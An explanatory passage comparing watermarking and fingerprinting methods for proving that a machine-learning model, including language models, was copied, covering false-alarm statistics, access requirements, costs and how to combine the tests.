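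*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a watermark in models that control robots stayed close to 100% detectable after fine-tuning on different tasks. The premise that copiers can remove watermarks therefore holds for some designs and some kinds of retraining, but not in general.

Comparison tests don't clearly outperform watermarks on distilled language models either. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 2-7B was trained on Mistral-7B's answers. A method using secret prompts distinguished the copy from independent models with an AUC of 0.88, while the older TRAP scored 0.50, no better than guessing. All the reported scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test involved very few comparisons. *AttnDiff* (2026) states that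 distillation and pruning can disturb fingerprints as well as watermarks.

### What a watermark can prove

A watermark can identify a model's owner, which a small distance between two models cannot do. It can also distinguish a copy from a model that only shares the same origin. For example, two companies might fine-tune the same university model, and one might add a watermark to its version. A direct copy of that version should contain the watermark, but the other company's model should not, however similar its behaviour.

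The owner could also give each business partner a version with a different string. If a model leaked, as Mistral's Miqu did, the owner could use the string to tell which partner's version it was.

For some watermarks, the owner can also calculate the chance of an accidental match. TwinMark's simplest test treats the bits of an unrelated model as fair coin tosses:

p = probability of at least M heads in K tosses

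Here K is the length of the string and M is the number of matching bits. If 57 of 64 bits match, p is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Karim and colleagues also tested ten unmarked classifiers without a false alarm, but pointed out that ten models can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. The much smaller p-value relies on the string being chosen at random, so it doesn't require testing many unmarked models.

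Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the coin-toss assumption is reasonable for their weight watermark too. With 128 fair tosses, the share of wrong bits should average 50% with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Their two groups of independent networks averaged 50.3% and 50.6%, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 4.3 points.

This advantage doesn't extend to every watermark. *DeepTracer* (2025) classifies an image model as stolen if it gives the secret label to more than 20% of marked pictures, a cut-off its developers chose by testing many marked and unmarked models. PROSE combines a calculation with measurements from controls:

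threshold = Mp₀ + √[(M/2) ln(1/α)]

M is the number of questions, α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and p₀ is the highest plausible share of matching answers from an unmarked model. With 100 questions, an α of 0.001 and a p₀ of 0.0295, the formula gives 21.5, which Sun and colleagues round up to 22. But they estimated p₀ from unmarked control models. An independent model that learned a similar style of maths answer could match more often, and the stated limit would then not apply to it.

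Zhu and colleagues' shuffled-neuron test gives an exact p-value, so watermarks are not the only method with a calculated false-alarm rate. Both watermarks and comparison tests need registration before a dispute.

### Access, disclosure and controls

The fourth premise, that a comparison test needs no preparation, is the strongest. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes watermarking as assuming control over training. Adding a watermark can take little work. Xu and colleagues added DNF by training a small set of extra weights on 3,000 examples. But the owner has to do this before others obtain the model, so only a comparison test is available for unmarked models already in circulation.

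In a dispute, comparison tests and watermarks differ less in the preparation they need, because an owner who relies on a comparison test should have registered the reference model in advance. Registering a model takes less effort than adding a watermark.

A comparison test also requires the owner to disclose more than a watermark check does. Chen and colleagues assume the owner will give full access to the reference model, and to its training data and training details if necessary. A judge who generates the test inputs needs the model's weights, which may be the trade secret the owner is trying to protect. To check a watermark, the judge needs only the secret mark and access to the suspect model. But revealing the mark could allow other copiers to train it away.

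Limited access to the suspect model constrains both methods. A competitor is unlikely to hand over its weights without a court order, and without them a tester can't use the weight watermark or DeepJudge's white-box distances. Many language-model services also return only text.

Training control models is the other large expense. DeepJudge used 24 for each task, which is affordable for a small image classifier. Chen and colleagues cite a cost of $1.6 million for training BERT, so 24 controls of that kind would cost $38.4 million, and today's large models cost far more. The owner of a language model therefore has to use public models as controls, even though they may differ from the reference model in design and training data.

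Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, present TOPF, a test that needs only text output from the suspect model. It sends the suspect up to 20 ordinary questions. The owner then calculates how probable each token of the answers is under the reference model and under three public models. A small trained network turns these probabilities into a score, which is high if the suspect resembles the reference model more than the public ones.

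At a false-alarm rate of 3%, TOPF detected between 54% and 100% of the derived models, depending on the original model. HuRef, which uses the weights, detected between 89% and 92%. With a threshold fixed beforehand, TOPF was correct 82% to 96% of the time. The derived models included fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions, but no distilled ones. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof", which is sensible at these error rates.

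### Choosing a method, or using both

For a model already released without a watermark, the best test depends on how much access there is to the suspect model. If the suspect's weights are public, or a court orders their disclosure, a test with an exact p-value is better than DeepJudge's thresholds and needs no controls. Public weights also let outsiders look for copying. According to Xu and colleagues' survey of language-model copyright protection, the Llama3-V team withdrew a model in 2024 after public scrutiny and admitted deriving it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper credit.

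An owner about to share weights with partners has good reason to watermark them. The watermark reduces accuracy only slightly, and each partner can receive a different string. It won't help if a partner puts the copy behind a service that the owner can only query, so the owner may also want a trigger watermark.

Extraction from a paid service is the hardest case for both methods. Ordinary triggers are a poor choice for it. TwinMark and PROSE are more promising, but each works only if the copier trains on outputs that carry the mark. Black-box DeepJudge identified six of nine extracted networks in Luan and colleagues' tests, so a comparison test is worth running even if the watermark is missing.

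Using comparison tests and watermarks together should help because they fail for different reasons. Similar training data can make two independent models behave alike, but it won't reproduce a watermark's secret random string. Adversarial training let CIFAR-10 copies evade DeepJudge's black-box test but left the weight watermark almost intact. Extraction erased that watermark, but RobD and JSD could often detect the resulting copies. Chen and colleagues expect owners to need watermarking, fingerprinting and testing, although they did not test a combination.

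The owner has to decide before testing how to combine the results. If a positive result from either test is enough, and each test wrongly flags 1% of independent models, the combined false positive rate can be as high as 2%. If the owner requires both and their errors are unrelated, the rate drops to 0.01%, but the owner misses every copy that has lost its watermark. The owner could investigate if either test is positive, but make an accusation only if both are positive or one has an extremely small p-value. If a model closely matches the owner's but lacks the watermark, the owner would then check whether it was extracted from the owner's model or whether the two share a common ancestor.
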